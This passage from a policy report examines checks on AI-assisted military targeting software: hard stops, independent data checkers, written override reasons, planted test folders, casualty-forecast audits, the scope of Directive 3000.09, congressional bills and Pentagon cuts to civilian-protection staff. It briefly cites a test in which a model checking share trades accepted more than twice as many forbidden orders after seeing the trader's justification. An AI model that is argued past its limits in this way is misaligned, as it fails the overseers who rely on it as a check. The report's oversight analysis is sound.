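A hard stop, which staff cannot dismiss the way they can dismiss a warning, addresses the failure that CNN's sources described at Minab. It might delay a strike by minutes if a duty officer can settle the question, or by hours if someone has to obtain a new image. A rocket launcher could fire in that time, so an officer needs the power to lift a stop quickly.

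The power to clear hard stops is also the easiest way to defeat them. If anyone on shift can clear 200 with one click, a hard stop is no better than a warning. The software should make people clear each stop separately, and someone outside the strike team should approve any change to the settings that trigger stops. Staff who face hundreds of false alarms will demand a shortcut, so a hard stop suits a specific finding, such as "possible school", better than a minor gap in the paperwork.

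### A checker with different data

In Belgrade and Minab, reviewers trusted records that contained the original error. A checker that uses other data, such as public maps and recent images, could catch such an error. The search takes minutes, so most of the added work is for analysts, who must resolve any mismatches.

This measure fails if the second source depends on the first without staff realizing it. A contractor might fill gaps in a new database by copying the old one, or someone cleaning up the data might change one record to match the other. To prevent this, staff need to record where each entry came from and count entries with the same origin only once.

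The checker should use different data, not just a second language model, because two models that read the same outdated record will probably both conclude that the building is a barracks. The checker should also not see the argument for the strike. In the share-trading test described earlier, one model accepted more than twice as many forbidden orders when it saw the trader's explanation.

### Written reasons and planted errors

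If officers had to write a reason whenever they overrode a flag, investigators could later see who dismissed it and why. Writing reasons for 100 overrides would take five hours at three minutes each. Officers could defeat the rule by pasting "operational necessity" into every box, or by letting a language model write the reasons. A better form would require officers to enter the fact that resolves the flag. For a possible school, that might be the date and source of an image showing what the building is now. Someone outside the strike team could then read a sample of the entries.

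A team could still invent a plausible reason, just as the team that relabelled a house as a weapons factory gave a false category, but a false statement with a person's name on it is easier to investigate than a click.

Reviewers should have to justify an override only when it lets a strike go ahead. If they also had to justify holding back a target that the software had cleared, being cautious would take more work than approving the strike.

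Requiring written reasons doesn't help when the software misses a protected site, because the reviewer has no flag to override. To address this, a supervisor can plant test cases, target folders that the software reports as "clear" although the images show a clinic or school, and count how many the reviewers catch. In the prescribing experiment, the medical students did worst in the equivalent situation.

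A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of planted sites that reviewers catch. If they catch 12 of 20, their true rate could be from about 36 to 81 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 53 to 67 percent. At 14 minutes a folder, 20 folders take almost five hours and 200 take about 47, so a command would probably have to combine results from several weeks.

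Test folders with planted errors are dangerous because a reviewer who misses the error approves a strike on a protected place. The software must remove every test folder before it can reach a strike unit, whatever the reviewer decides. Reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes, and commanders may suspend the tests when a war begins, which is when reviewers have the least time. The results matter only if they lead to changes, such as giving each reviewer fewer targets when too many errors get through.

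### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Comparing casualty forecasts with outcomes would show whether the estimates are too low. This wouldn't delay strikes, but it would take a lot of work afterwards. If analysts investigated a random 5 percent of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran and spent 16 hours on each, they would need 10,800 hours, or more than five people for a year. The sample has to be random because strikes reported to have harmed civilians are not typical.

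A command could defeat this measure by counting only the deaths it can confirm from the air and recording the rest as zero. In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the Iran campaign, told senators he knew of only one incident that had harmed civilians, in Minab, after more than 13,600 US strikes. When a senator asked about reports of damage to 22 schools and several hospitals, he replied, "There's no way we can corroborate that", according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026). Airwars had recorded more than 300 incidents, though its figure covers the whole conflict, including Israel's strikes. Analysts need a separate category for "unknown" cases, because treating every unconfirmed case as harmless would make almost any forecast of zero look correct.

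Hudson proposes a stronger response to bad outcomes. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a suspension of the software in comparable missions until an independent review had examined its data and the approval process, and the Pentagon would have to explain its role publicly. He borrows the idea from software engineering, where some teams stop releasing new versions once a service has failed too often. A suspension could be very damaging during a war. Staff might also lose the software's search for protected places, so they would need enough practice to do it by hand.

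### Could strict checks work in a large war?

The main objection to strict checks is the pace of a war with China, in which David Deptula expects thousands of targets a day. This table assumes 5,000 targets a day, half an hour to resolve each flag, and analysts working 12-hour shifts.

| Share of targets flagged | Hours of review a day | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 5 |
| 10% | 250 | 21 |
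| 30% | 750 | 63 |

Even the last row is feasible for a large military, but only if it has trained the analysts beforehand. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, similarly found that career paths for civilian-protection specialists would help the department expand quickly in a large conflict.

The objection is stronger when it concerns missing information. An enemy might shoot down drones and jam communications, and an age limit could then block almost every target after 90 days without new images. US troops or civilians under enemy attack could die because of the delay.

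Commanders could vary the checks with the risk. A railway station in a city needs much more checking for nearby schools than a warship far out at sea. The Joint Chiefs of Staff already make target vetting optional for a similar reason. A senior commander might also extend the age limit for one type of target, in writing and for 24 hours at a time, while keeping the hard stop for evidence of a protected site. Such exceptions can become routine, so they should expire automatically.

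A large war also does little to excuse old records about fixed buildings, because staff can examine those buildings in peacetime. The US had years to prepare the list that included Minab.

### Why Directive 3000.09 leaves most of this software out

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and last updated it in 2023. It concerns how people exercise judgement when they use such weapons.

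The directive clearly covers a missile that chooses its own target within a set area. It largely does not cover software that ranks 1,000 buildings, checks them against the no-strike list (NSL) and passes the results to a commander, because a person still selects the target and orders the attack. This is true even if the person decides in only twenty seconds. The law of war still applies, but the directive's special reviews of autonomous weapons generally do not.

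The House Armed Services Committee wants to close this gap with its version of the annual defense bill, which would extend the policy to AI that supports or "materially" influences decisions about force, including target development and weaponeering, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The no-strike check is part of target development and the damage estimate is closely tied to weaponeering, so the policy would probably cover both.

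Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". He told the magazine that traditional planning has built-in checks because people with different expertise take part, but that it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its plan. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also supports oversight but worries that Congress would be slow to loosen the limits as the technology improves.

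### What the bills in Congress would require

Several senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026, and four provisions in those bills bear closely on these checks. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act has a standard for error rates, Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026 (HALO Act) covers testing and legal judgement, and Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 covers uncertain results. The table draws on the bills and on Just Security's comparison of them.

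| Provision | Bill | Main weakness for these checks |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates no higher than those of trained operators | Slotkin | Applies only when the defense secretary waives a ban on certain autonomous weapons |
| Tests in realistic conditions with civilians present | Schiff | Covers "weapon systems", which may not include a planning platform |
| Further human review of uncertain or anomalous results | Gillibrand | Does not help when the software is confidently wrong |
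| Operators analyse results under the law of war | Schiff | Does not say how much time or information they need |

Even if Slotkin's standard covered no-strike checks, it would be hard to apply to them, because nobody has published how often trained analysts miss protected sites. A system could also miss sites at the same rate per target as people do and still miss more in total if it allowed many more strikes, as in the earlier worked example.

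Gillibrand's bill would most clearly cover automated checks because it would class AI that supports lethal targeting as "high-consequence", including AI that combines intelligence or recommends targets. A senior Pentagon official would have to approve each use in writing after realistic testing and a legal review. The Pentagon would also need logs, a way to override the system and a fallback procedure in case it failed. The requirement to escalate uncertain results would help in a case like the relocated clinic, where the no-strike list and an email disagree. It would have helped less at Minab if the software had received only records that consistently identified the site as military.

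Schiff's bill comes closer to requiring some of the design measures. Systems would have to show operators the quality and sufficiency of the system's data in real or near-real time, which could reveal that an image is seven years old. They would also have to record operators' actions for later review. The bill covers software that recommends targets or courses of action, but only if it is part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system. The Pentagon could argue that the Maven Smart System is not such a weapon system.

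Another bill, from Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects people's skills. The study could show whether analysts who rely on software can still prepare an estimate by hand.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve its own defense bill, which includes parts of these proposals (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*). The AI provisions largely follow a bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Kelly also added a provision on human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

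The committee's bill covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. It would require realistic testing, a record of failures, and training in how to question and override the software. Commanders would need to be able to supervise and stop the use of force, and to understand the context in which they use a system. The bill keeps Slotkin's ban on autonomous weapons without adequate human judgement but drops the waiver, which was the reason for her error-rate test.

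Just Security points out that the Senate proposals do not limit the pace of AI-enabled operations, and that none systematically requires an assessment of a system's potential harm to civilians before forces use it. A commander could therefore meet the requirement for human control while approving hundreds of targets a day.

None of these provisions is law yet. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the defense bill. A new House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, is dated 8 December 2026 and appears to be the compromise between the two chambers. The provisions described here come from the summer versions, and the final law may change or omit them.

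### The staff who were meant to do this work

The Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022 included some of these measures. It set 11 objectives and 133 actions, to be finished by the end of September 2025. It called for red teams to challenge the assumptions behind a target, and for a shared database of civilian harm, which analysts could have used to compare forecasts with outcomes.

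The Department of Defense Inspector General reported in May 2026 that the Pentagon had made real progress by February 2025 but did not fully achieve any of the objectives on time. Slow hiring and weak oversight had already caused delays. In February 2025, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supports commands with training and analysis. That May, the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre. By April 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision on the proposals, but much of the work had stopped.

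The Army halted funding for red-team instructors and for the database. Users who tested the database had found it unusable, but cancelling it left the centre without a tool it needed for its legal duties.

The inspector general also found that the Joint Staff had not set a common level of certainty for identifying a target. Without one, each command's software could apply a different threshold. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had asked only for standard terms to describe certainty.

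The centre shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine (seven civilians and two service members) by the end of the year, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). US Central Command's own team went from ten people to one. Officials said the nine may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike.

The centre built a prototype AI assistant by giving AskSage, an Army AI platform, access to its data on civilian harm. The assistant helps staff analyse the civilian environment around an operation, and several Army units have asked to use it. It reportedly cuts the time needed by 97 percent, which would reduce a ten-hour assessment to 18 minutes. That could leave time for careful review, but nobody has published how accurate the assessments are, and the centre now has few people to check them.

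The Pentagon denies that the cuts break the law. Elbridge Colby, its policy chief, wrote to the inspector general that the department had appointed the senior official the law requires and that the centre still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance, and said the centre and related policies should reflect "the current leadership's priorities". He expected a review of those policies to finish by the end of 2026. The Joint Staff said it already shares lessons with commands and that sharing them faster could reduce their quality.

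The inspector general answered that appointing an official is not enough, because the law also requires that person to oversee a working policy. The inspector general warned that the department "may not" be complying. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports that Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader that the service was violating the law.

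Joint Staff and command officials told the inspector general that the cuts increase the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes, and that striking misidentified targets wastes munitions. But one defense official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre.
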